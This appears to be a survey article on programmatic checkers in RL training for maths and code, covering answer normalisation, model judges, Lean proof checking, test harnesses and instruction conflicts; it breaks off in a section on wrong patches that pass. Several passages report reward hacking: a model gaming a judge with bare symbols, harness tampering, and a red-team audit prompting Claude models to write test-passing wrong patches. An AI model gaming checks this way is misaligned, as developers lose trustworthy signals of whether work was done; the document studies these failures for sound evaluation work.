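# Programmatic checks as training signals in code and mathematics, and their limits for behavioural constraints

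## Programs that grade answers: terms and history

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a computer program determines whether a response earns a reward. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a stored solution or run the model's code. The method grew out of benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with automatic scoring. The program checks only the property it was written to test. This is a problem when a model must also follow instructions about how to behave, because such instructions can conflict with each other and even forbid the correct answer.

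### Basic terms

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. It builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each token with some probability, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over responses, which the field calls a policy. To train by reward, a developer samples responses from the model, gives each one a number, and adjusts the model to make responses with high numbers more probable.

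The number can come indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, is trained to predict their choices. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model's response was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. After training on many such choices, the reward model can score responses that no person has read.

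Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, a program that reads a finished response and returns pass or fail. Papers often call the checker a verifier, although some authors use that word for a trained model. The simplest kind is the final-answer check, which compares the answer at the end of a response with the reference answer, the correct answer stored with the problem. Nothing before the answer affects the result. For code, the checker usually runs the generated program on test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones.

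A checker produces a false positive when it passes a wrong response and a false negative when it fails a correct one. For example, a checker that compares characters may fail a response ending in "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. False positives are harder to count because the number depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi argue that if the designer wanted valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive, even though the checker correctly matched it to the reference answer.

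In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared grading an outcome with grading the steps that led to it, using school-level word problems and a single base model. For the outcome version, they sampled 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model on them. Its only human-written steps were the five worked examples in the prompt. For the process version, they trained the model to imitate complete human solutions. At test time, each model answered by majority vote over 96 attempts.

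The two versions got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% for the outcome version and 22.3% for the process version. Annotators then read solutions with correct answers and found at least one mistake in the steps of 19.8% of the outcome version's solutions and 11.4% of the process version's. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators had to see the mistake and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. A final-answer check would not have detected the gap, because every solution the annotators read had a correct answer.

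In the same experiments, however, the rate of faulty steps fell to 5.5% when Uesato and colleagues trained against a learned reward model instead of the final answer alone, and also used that model to choose among solutions. The reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with those labels. The researchers found this surprising and cautioned that it might be peculiar to the dataset. Outcome labels can evidently carry some information about reasoning, at least on simple arithmetic, but a pass or fail on the answer does not provide it directly.

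### From answer matching to RLVR

Answer matching began as a way to score models. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (March 2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released 12,500 high school competition problems, each with a worked solution and a boxed final answer. Because the box marked the answer's location and formatting rules gave most equivalent answers the same form, a program could score by exact match, without a formal proof system or a measure of text similarity. Models at the time answered between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems correctly.

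OpenAI's GSM8K followed in October 2021, with 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to estimate whether a solution was correct and used it to choose among 100 candidates. This "verifier" was a neural network, but its training labels came from checking final answers. The researchers acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would reach the right answer and be labelled correct.

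Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy improved as they gave a learned verifier more candidate solutions to choose from, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. A wide enough search could find such solutions even though the generating model had not been trained to produce them.

By 2022 the convention was explicit. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the paper on Google's Minerva models, counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

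Code allowed a stricter test because a computer can run it. Early work rewarded a model for code that compiled, according to the short history in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023). Later work rewarded code that passed unit tests, which feed a program an input and compare its output with the expected one. At Salesforce, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *CodeRL* with a graded reward: −1.0 for code that did not compile, −0.6 for code that crashed, −0.3 for code that failed any test and +1.0 for code that passed them all. They ran the code because earlier studies had found that a program's textual similarity to a reference solution is a very poor indicator of whether the program works. Running the code has remained the preferred basis for the reward, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends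 it for code generation wherever a compiler or tests can check the result.

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The method keeps the usual objective of training on human feedback but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. Lambert and colleagues presented it as novel, but acknowledged that it could be seen as a simpler form of existing approaches and that earlier work had already used it to improve mathematical skills alone. Their contribution was to make it a regular stage in training a general-purpose model. In their first tests, the stage raised an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6% and its MATH score from 42.0% to 43.7%. A 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%, probably because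 there was little left to gain.

Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems. The other half asked for a response that met a constraint a program could test, such as a minimum length. So RLVR included checks on instruction-following from the beginning, but only for instructions simple enough for each to have its own test.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the approach famous in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. A program checked correctness by matching the boxed result or running test cases, and the format reward was chiefly for placing the reasoning between designated tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition,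 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The DeepSeek team preferred rules to a learned reward model for these tasks because they had observed that neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the model being trained learns to earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The team added that retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

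Their later practice fits the explanation. They used reward models on general requests when training the full R1 model, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. Lambert and colleagues also found that on GSM8K, adding a reward model's scores to the checker's verdict gave worse and noisier results than using the verdict alone. This evidence supports using rules rather than learned graders where both are available, but it does not show that rules are safe from exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that any dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

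Gupta and Joshi write in their 2026 survey that the method "now underpins most open reasoning models". They state this as background, without a count, and the claim does not cover closed models, whose developers disclose much less about training.

### Message roles and conflicting instructions

A GSM8K problem contains only one request, to solve it, but a chat model in a working product usually receives instructions from several parties. Its prompt consists of messages, each labelled with a role that marks its source. A system message comes from whoever operates the model or the product and sets standing rules for the conversation. A developer message comes from the programmer who builds an application on top of the model; many products have no separate developer role and put the application's rules in the system message. The user message is what the person types. Tool messages contain the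 output of programs the model has called, such as the text of a web page, which may include instructions written by a stranger.

Many of these instructions are behavioural constraints, which govern how the model acts or what it may say, not whether its answer is right. Examples include "reply in French" and "ask before deleting a file". A model can usually satisfy all its instructions. If the system message requires French and the user wants a short reply, it can reply briefly in French. An instruction conflict arises when no response can satisfy every instruction, such as when the system message requires French but the user insists on English. Developers resolve these conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, a rule that ranks the roles and typically places the system message above the user's.

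### A tutor that must not give the answer

The system message for a schoolchildren's arithmetic tutor might tell the model to give hints and never state the final answer. If a pupil asks for 17 × 24 and wants only the number, no response can satisfy both the system message and the pupil. If the system message takes precedence, the model should offer a hint, perhaps that the pupil could split 24 into 20 and 4, multiply 17 by each and add the results.

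A final-answer check with the reference answer 408 gives the opposite verdict. It passes the response "408", which is the correct product, and fails the hint, which contains no final answer to match. The check does not take the system message into account. In the GSM8K check that Lambert and colleagues describe, the program extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored one, so the verdict would be the same if the system message gave the opposite instruction or if there were no system message.

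The designers of such checks did not have tutors in mind, and the standard mathematics sets contain no rule against giving the answer. The mismatch would appear in training only if a developer added system messages to the problems and left the checker unchanged. It could also matter later, if a school uses a model trained on problems without system messages as a tutor. Education is a natural setting for this difficulty, since Uesato and colleagues observed that an answer without an understandable explanation may confuse a student more than it explains.

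A program that fails any response containing "408" would be easy to write. It is much harder to determine whether programs can reward the right choice in instruction conflicts generally, including those where the forbidden content is not a number. It is also much harder to determine how rewarding only the answer affects how closely a model follows its instructions.

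## Checking mathematical answers and formal proofs

A program only has to recognise the number 408 to grade the tutor's multiplication problem. A model can write many other answers in several ways, such as a fraction or a decimal, so a useful checker also has to recognise equivalent expressions. It does this with fixed rules, and its reliability depends heavily on text-processing details that have little to do with mathematics.

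### How an answer checker works

The checker first has to find the answer. Developers usually instruct the model to put it inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for formulas. The checker then takes the contents of the last box in the response. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give this rule as their example in *VerifyBench*, a test set for checkers. If the model solves the problem but leaves out the box, the checker has nothing to compare and marks the response wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

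Next, the program normalises both the answer and the reference answer by removing details that have no mathematical meaning. It might delete spaces, a final full stop and commands that only change the size of a bracket. It then makes up to three comparisons, and the response passes as soon as one succeeds.

1. **As text.** The program passes the response if the two strings are now identical.
2. **As numbers.** If it can convert both answers to decimals, it computes |response − reference| / |reference| and passes the response if the result is within a tolerance, such as 0.0001 (0.01%). The tolerance allows for rounding.
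3. **Symbolically.** A computer algebra system, such as the Python library SymPy, converts both answers into expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. This comparison can establish that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1. It is also the slowest of the three, so checkers usually impose a time limit.

Suppose that the reference answer is 1/2 and four responses end as follows.

| Response | Comparison that should settle it | Correct verdict | How a checker can go wrong |
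|---|---|---|---|
| `0.5` | As numbers, because both equal 0.5 | Pass | It compares only text, or cannot convert 1/2 to a decimal |
| `\frac{2}{4}` | Symbolically, because 2/4 − 1/2 simplifies to 0 | Pass | It cannot parse the LaTeX fraction, or crashes |
| `1/2.` | As text, once the full stop has gone | Pass | It leaves the full stop in place |
| `0.51` | None, because the response is 2% too large | Fail | Its tolerance is 2% or more |

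The table counts anything equal to 1/2 as correct, but a teacher who asked for a fraction in lowest terms would reject 2/4. Other answers are equivalent only in the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that failed the response "45°" because the reference answer was π/4. The question asked for an angle, and both answers give the same angle in different units. None of the three comparisons uses the question, so they cannot account for such context.

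### Correct answers that checkers reject

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often widely used checkers make these mistakes, without human grading. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection, and rewrote them using 43 rules. Some rules preserved an answer's meaning, for instance by adding a line break or converting a fraction to a decimal, so any rejection was a false negative. Others changed the meaning, for instance by altering a whole number by one, so any acceptance was a false positive. The rules and four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

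The best checker, a string normaliser from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics, accepted 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. A program that makes the three comparisons above accepted 87.3%. The other two checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. It accepted 79.9% when set to extract LaTeX and 53.8% when set to extract plain expressions, and the two configurations gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. A model's benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that, according to Xin, papers almost never report.

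Each checker's score covers only the kinds of rewrite that Xin judged it was built to handle, so the number of rewrites behind each score ranges from 22,953 to 31,266, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. These exclusions probably make the gap look smaller than it is, since the plain-expression configuration rejected most of the rewrites that Xin excluded from its score. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-comparison program scores slightly higher than the string normaliser.

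Many of the rejections had trivial causes. Both configurations of Math-Verify rejected `\frac{1}{2}.` when the reference answer was the same fraction without the full stop. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's failures. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one checker accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers and had blamed LaTeX parsing, which would be much harder to fix.

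But the 93.0% partly reflects the test's design. About half of the rewrites used to score the LaTeX configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewrites of sets and intervals, which were much rarer in the test. Fixing the text processing would remove most of the failures that Xin counted, but a developer whose problems often have sets as answers would still lose many correct responses.

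The three-comparison program failed for a different reason. It gave the right verdict on every equivalent rewrite it could parse, but it could not parse 12.7% of them, including all 2,062 fractions that were not in lowest terms, such as 2/4. A training system that withholds the reward whenever the checker crashes would treat all the unparsed rewrites as wrong.

The same program also accepted every response that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. These false positives are predictable from the program's tolerance of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. An error that small may not matter in a measured length, but it makes the answer to a counting problem wrong. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. The program's false-positive rate on these tests was 16.0% averaged over all sizes of answer,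 which doesn't show the jump at 10,000.

Xin's rewrites show what a checker can get wrong, but models do not produce all the rewritten forms equally often. Huang and colleagues instead tested checkers on 8,000 responses that models had written to problems from four training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The researchers computed precision, the share of passed responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that pass.

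On responses from the strongest model in the study, all three rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at most 1% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Recall was lower, averaging 0.86 for a checker that mainly matches strings and 0.92 and 0.93 for two that parse LaTeX, one of them Math-Verify. Math-Verify did considerably better than in Xin's audit, probably because models seldom put a stray full stop or line break inside the box. High precision on this sample does not rule out a fault like the off-by-one threshold, which appears only with large numbers.

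Recall also fell as the models that wrote the responses became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. On a set of general science questions, the three checkers' recall was 0.35 to 0.58. Equivalent science answers can differ in ways that algebra does not cover. In *VerifyBench*, for example, human annotators counted "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, but no symbolic simplification turns one into the other.

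In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only responses that a checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed these rejections, and a response counted as correct only if both models marked it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

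The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses. The 87,000 false negatives are less than a tenth of all the model's responses, which is compatible with the recall that Huang and colleagues found. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then by differences of notation, such as writing a range as an interval or as an inequality. Better normalisation would help with formatting, but recognising that a sentence and a formula give the same answer requires some understanding of language.

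### Adding a model judge

Both teams therefore added a model judge, a language model that grades responses. The rules still check every response first, and only the rejected ones go to the judge, which either confirms the rejection or changes it to a pass. This saves computing power and keeps the reliable passes. However, because the judge never reviews a response that the rules have passed, it can reduce false negatives but cannot correct the rules' false positives, and it may add new ones.

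TinyV is a judge of this kind, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples. It reads the question, the reference answer and the answer from the model being trained, then outputs only "True" or "False". The researchers also tried a version that wrote out an analysis first, but it was too slow to use during training. TinyV added about 6% to the computation needed for training.

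With TinyV, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.8% when the rules alone set the reward. Almost all of this gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Xu and colleagues had chosen its 250 problems because their answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%. A second model, already specialised in mathematics, gained more on those three, from 55.3% to 56.9%. TinyV evidently helps most where the rules reject many correct answers, and less on problems with simple numerical answers.

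Huang and colleagues had similar success with a small DeepSeek model that had no special training as a judge. Adding it to the rules raised recall by about three percentage points on most of their datasets, and the model they trained with the combination averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone. They then fine-tuned the judge, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the responses that the rules had rejected.

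Training with the more accurate judge gave worse results. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grades for the same responses did not, and they fell steeply towards the end of training. The model had learned to submit a single symbol such as `{`, or a long run of meaningless text, which the judge accepted as matching the reference answer. Even the best version saved during training averaged 55.6%, about the same as with the rules alone. On a second set of training problems, the result was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore did not predict how well it would work once a model was trained against it.

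To find out which judges had this weakness, Huang and colleagues gave them deliberately worthless answers to 471 problems. The small DeepSeek model that had worked well in training accepted bare symbols as correct in 23.6% of cases. The researchers suspect that it had worked well only because the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw. Most judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool. xVerify, a family of judges that output only a verdict, was much more resistant. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the worthless answers in any of the six kinds of attack in the paper's main results.

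When Huang and colleagues used that version in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's grades, so they recommend judges that output only a verdict. The comparison does not isolate the effect of output format, because xVerify's developers also trained it on different data. If the format is responsible, TinyV would have the same advantage, although Xu and colleagues chose its short output for speed.

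### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A checker that recognises equivalent answers more reliably still doesn't check the reasoning behind them. Uesato and colleagues found faulty steps behind correct answers even on school-level word problems. Faulty reasoning can more easily accompany a correct answer on competition problems, because a solver can often guess the answer from a few small cases without being able to prove it.

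For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. Over four weeks, these graders marked more than 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. One part of the study used 112 problems with a definite final answer, and the graders assessed the proofs only in solutions whose answer was right.

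Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy on these problems. Also requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Final-answer accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that Gemini was much more likely to support its answers with valid arguments. Grader disagreement is unlikely to explain the difference, because two people who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

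The gap can be far larger. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier manual grading of solutions to 455 problems from the Olympiad's shortlists. Among solutions with the right final answer, only 12.5% of those by OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% of those by o3-mini were fully correct. For three other models, including DeepSeek's R1, the figure was zero. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

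Programs can check some intermediate steps if the model writes them as code. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) divided each problem into parts and had a model write a Python function for each part that needed computation. Hidden tests then checked the functions separately from the final answer. After training, the model gave the right final answer to 67.50% of 400 problems but met all the requirements on only 52.25%. The requirements include correct formatting, so not all of the difference comes from faulty mathematics.

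Liu and Xie give an example of why it is not enough to run the code and compare its output with the answer. Their problem asks for a probability, and the solution has to treat even and odd numbers differently. A faulty program treats them alike, runs without an error and produces 6/7, the same answer as in the response. The correct answer is 265/357. A separate test of the even case locates the mistake, but somebody has to anticipate that step and write the test.

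A model judge could in principle read the whole proof. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports an attempt to build a benchmark from problems that ask for proofs. The strongest models were too expensive to use as graders, and the cheaper ones were either too inaccurate or biased towards particular models, so the benchmark uses problems with final answers instead.

### What a formal proof check guarantees

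Formal proof checking covers every step of a proof without a model judge. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A user first states the theorem formally and then supplies a proof, usually with tactics, which are commands that generate the detailed steps. Lean's kernel checks the finished proof and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions or theorems already checked. If any step is missing or invalid, the whole proof fails.

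A correct conclusion with an invalid proof therefore cannot pass. The kernel needs no reference answer or solution, so it can check an unfamiliar proof, or the first proof of an open problem, by the same rules as any other.

A proof checker's guarantee applies only to the formal statement. If an arithmetic tutor's system message told it not to give pupils the answer, it would disobey that message by giving a pupil a valid proof that 17 × 24 = 408.

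Formal proofs are also harder for models to write than informal ones. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues studied this using problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a sample in ordinary mathematical language, while the best comparable formal model, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of the full set in Lean. A more elaborate private system, Seed-Prover, had reached 50%. These results date from mid-2025, and the first two come from different selections of problems, but they explain why developers did not just replace answer checking with Lean.

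In training, Lean has mainly been used for specialised provers, which are models that write formal proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, both from 2025, learned to write proofs through reinforcement learning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) still lists both among recent systems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also breaks a theorem into smaller goals, each of which Lean can check.

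Another approach is to translate an ordinary answer into Lean and then try to prove it. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for one such system, well below the 99% that Huang and colleagues measured for simple rules. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, is unlikely to be the cause of the errors, but the translation into Lean can be wrong.

### When the formal statement is not the intended problem

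Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks for errors of this kind. Some come from the way Lean defines ordinary operations. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The obvious-looking statement "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" is therefore false, because the left side equals 1 when n is 0. A translator who forgets these definitions can produce a statement that resembles the original problem but means something different.

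Other statements leave out part of the problem. In one case, the original problem was to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but the Lean version required only the proof. A model could therefore earn full marks without doing the second part.

A formal statement can also be provable simply because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the smallest number of places after which it repeats. Its formal statement assumed that no smaller number was a period, but Lean could easily prove that one was (presumably zero, since any sequence repeats after zero places). A prover could therefore complete a valid proof without doing any combinatorics.

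Sometimes the original problem is wrong, so even a faithful translation of it requires a proof of something false. ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek released with its prover, contains an exercise about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the exercise gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, which swaps x and u in the correct formula, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

These errors have affected results outside benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online database. The formal statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof, which the kernel correctly accepted.

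To search for errors on a larger scale, the researchers wrote programs that scan Lean statements for common hazards, such as division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Most are warnings that a person still has to assess, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total is not a count of defective problems. A language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed 35% of them.

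The firmest findings are the 398 that came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem. ProverBench accounts for 208 of them, nearly all because its files introduce statements as axioms or leave proofs unfinished. FormalMath, though by far the largest benchmark, had only 141 in its full set of 5,560 problems.

Such defects can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements of 20 problems whose proven defects had made them impossible to solve. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, the provers' scores fell on a corrected version that restored the full content of some overly weak statements. The same errors in a training set would make some rewards unattainable and others too easy to earn.

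The surrounding software can also fail to apply the kernel's check properly. A bug fixed in Lean 4.20.0 allowed one tactic to report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Another risk is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean lets later proofs use the unproved statement, so a prover could cite the theorem it was supposed to prove. The Lean community has released a stricter checking program, comparator, which limits the axioms a proof may use and forbids some unsafe tactics.

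No similar fix exists for formal statements that don't match the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked two language models to compare 92 formal statements with the original problems and identify six kinds of error. One of the models, GPT-5.2, found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The researchers recommend using such models to select statements that need attention and leaving the final decision to human experts.

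## Checking programs by running tests

A checker for mathematics often fails because it doesn't recognise that two differently written answers are equal. A checker for code avoids this problem by running the program, so two programs with no line in common both pass if they produce the right outputs. Whether a program passes depends on which outputs the checker tests, and on software that has to run unfamiliar code safely and report the results accurately.

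### From a response to a reward

The software that runs the tests is called the test harness. For a short problem, such as writing a single function, it works in four steps.

1. It extracts the code from the response, usually from a marked block, and discards the explanation around it.
2. It runs the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, because nobody has read the code and it might delete files. A time limit stops programs that are too slow or never finish.
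3. It gives the program each test's input and compares the output with the expected one. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure.
4. It converts the results into a reward, which is either all-or-nothing or the fraction of tests passed.

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. A function counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains.

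A reward based on the fraction of tests passed gives a model some guidance when none of its attempts passes every test, but it also rewards wrong programs. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, ran model-written solutions to competition problems with about 25 tests each and time limits of at most three seconds. Their hardest comparisons used incorrect programs that had passed 70% to 90% of the tests. A fractional reward would give such a program most of the reward for a correct one.

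The researchers had also selected the problems for the quality of their tests, which had to accept more than 90% of the correct solutions that people had submitted and reject more than 90% of the incorrect ones. Even carefully selected tests can therefore reject some correct programs and accept some incorrect ones.

### Repairs to existing software

Many current coding tasks require changing a large program rather than writing a new function. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub issues, which are bug reports or feature requests for public software projects. The model receives an issue and the project's repository (its files) and produces a patch, a set of changes to those files.

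OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of hidden test for each task, and a patch has to pass all the tests of both kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original repository and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should continue to do so. If an issue reports that an invoice total is rounded wrongly, a fail-to-pass test might check the total and a pass-to-pass test might check that the tax calculation still works.

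The harness for these tasks is more complicated. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The harness saves the model's changes as a patch and applies them to a fresh container, a packaged copy of the project with the software it needs. It then restores any test files that the model changed, adds the hidden tests and runs them. A program reads the test results and looks up the required tests by name.

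Earlier versions of this harness made errors unrelated to the patch. One component cut off test names at the first bracket. Another started up to 128 parallel processes for small test files and crashed, reporting that no tests had run. Leftover compiled files sometimes made the harness test the old code instead of the new. These versions also ran in the environment where the model had been working, so changes outside the patch could affect the grade, and models could tamper with it.

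Dan and colleagues checked for such faults by confirming, for every task, that the original reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, requires the same. These two checks can expose a broken harness, but they don't show how it will grade a patch that partly fixes the issue or fixes it in an unusual way.

### Why passing tests do not prove a program correct

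A test checks a program's behaviour on one input, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could test. The following simplified Python function should return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote the original version for HumanEval, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example.

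```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line sorts the shared elements correctly. The third converts them back into a set, which can undo the sorting because sets have no guaranteed order. Three tests from HumanEval do not reveal the mistake, but a fourth does.

| First list | Second list | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
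| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three results are right by luck. The standard Python interpreter stores a small set in eight slots and normally chooses a whole number's slot by its remainder when divided by 8. So 2, 3 and 4 stay in order, but 8 goes into the first slot, ahead of 1 and 6.

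Programmers often measure tests by coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Coverage would not help here, because any one of the three tests executes every line. Mutation testing is a stricter measure that introduces small bugs into a correct program, for instance by changing "<" to "≤", and counts how many the tests detect.

HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per problem, and in 2023 Liu, Xia and their colleagues increased this to 764.1. They first showed ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and asked it to write difficult inputs. A program then made thousands of small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discarded any input that the problem did not allow. They ran the reference solution on the remaining inputs to get the expected outputs.

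Across 26 models, the larger test set lowered scores by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each problem. It also moved two open models above ChatGPT, which they had not beaten on the original tests. These models are long out of date, but the result showed that a few hand-written tests could miss a substantial share of wrong programs.

More tests do not help if the reference solution is wrong, since its mistakes become the expected outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are faulty. A formal proof would cover every input, but a program's specification can be too weak, just as a Lean statement can. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. Its specification requires only that the result be at least a, so a program that always returns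 a would satisfy it.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers screened the candidate tasks for suitable tests and clear issue descriptions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined whether the tests for 49 of these tasks would still accept a wrong patch.

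For each task, Rajan gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. The model wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. When a patch passed, Rajan ran its code on 6 to 12 further inputs and compared the results with those of the reference patch. Rajan repeated the experiment three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the reference excerpt.

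| Model writing the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference appears on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

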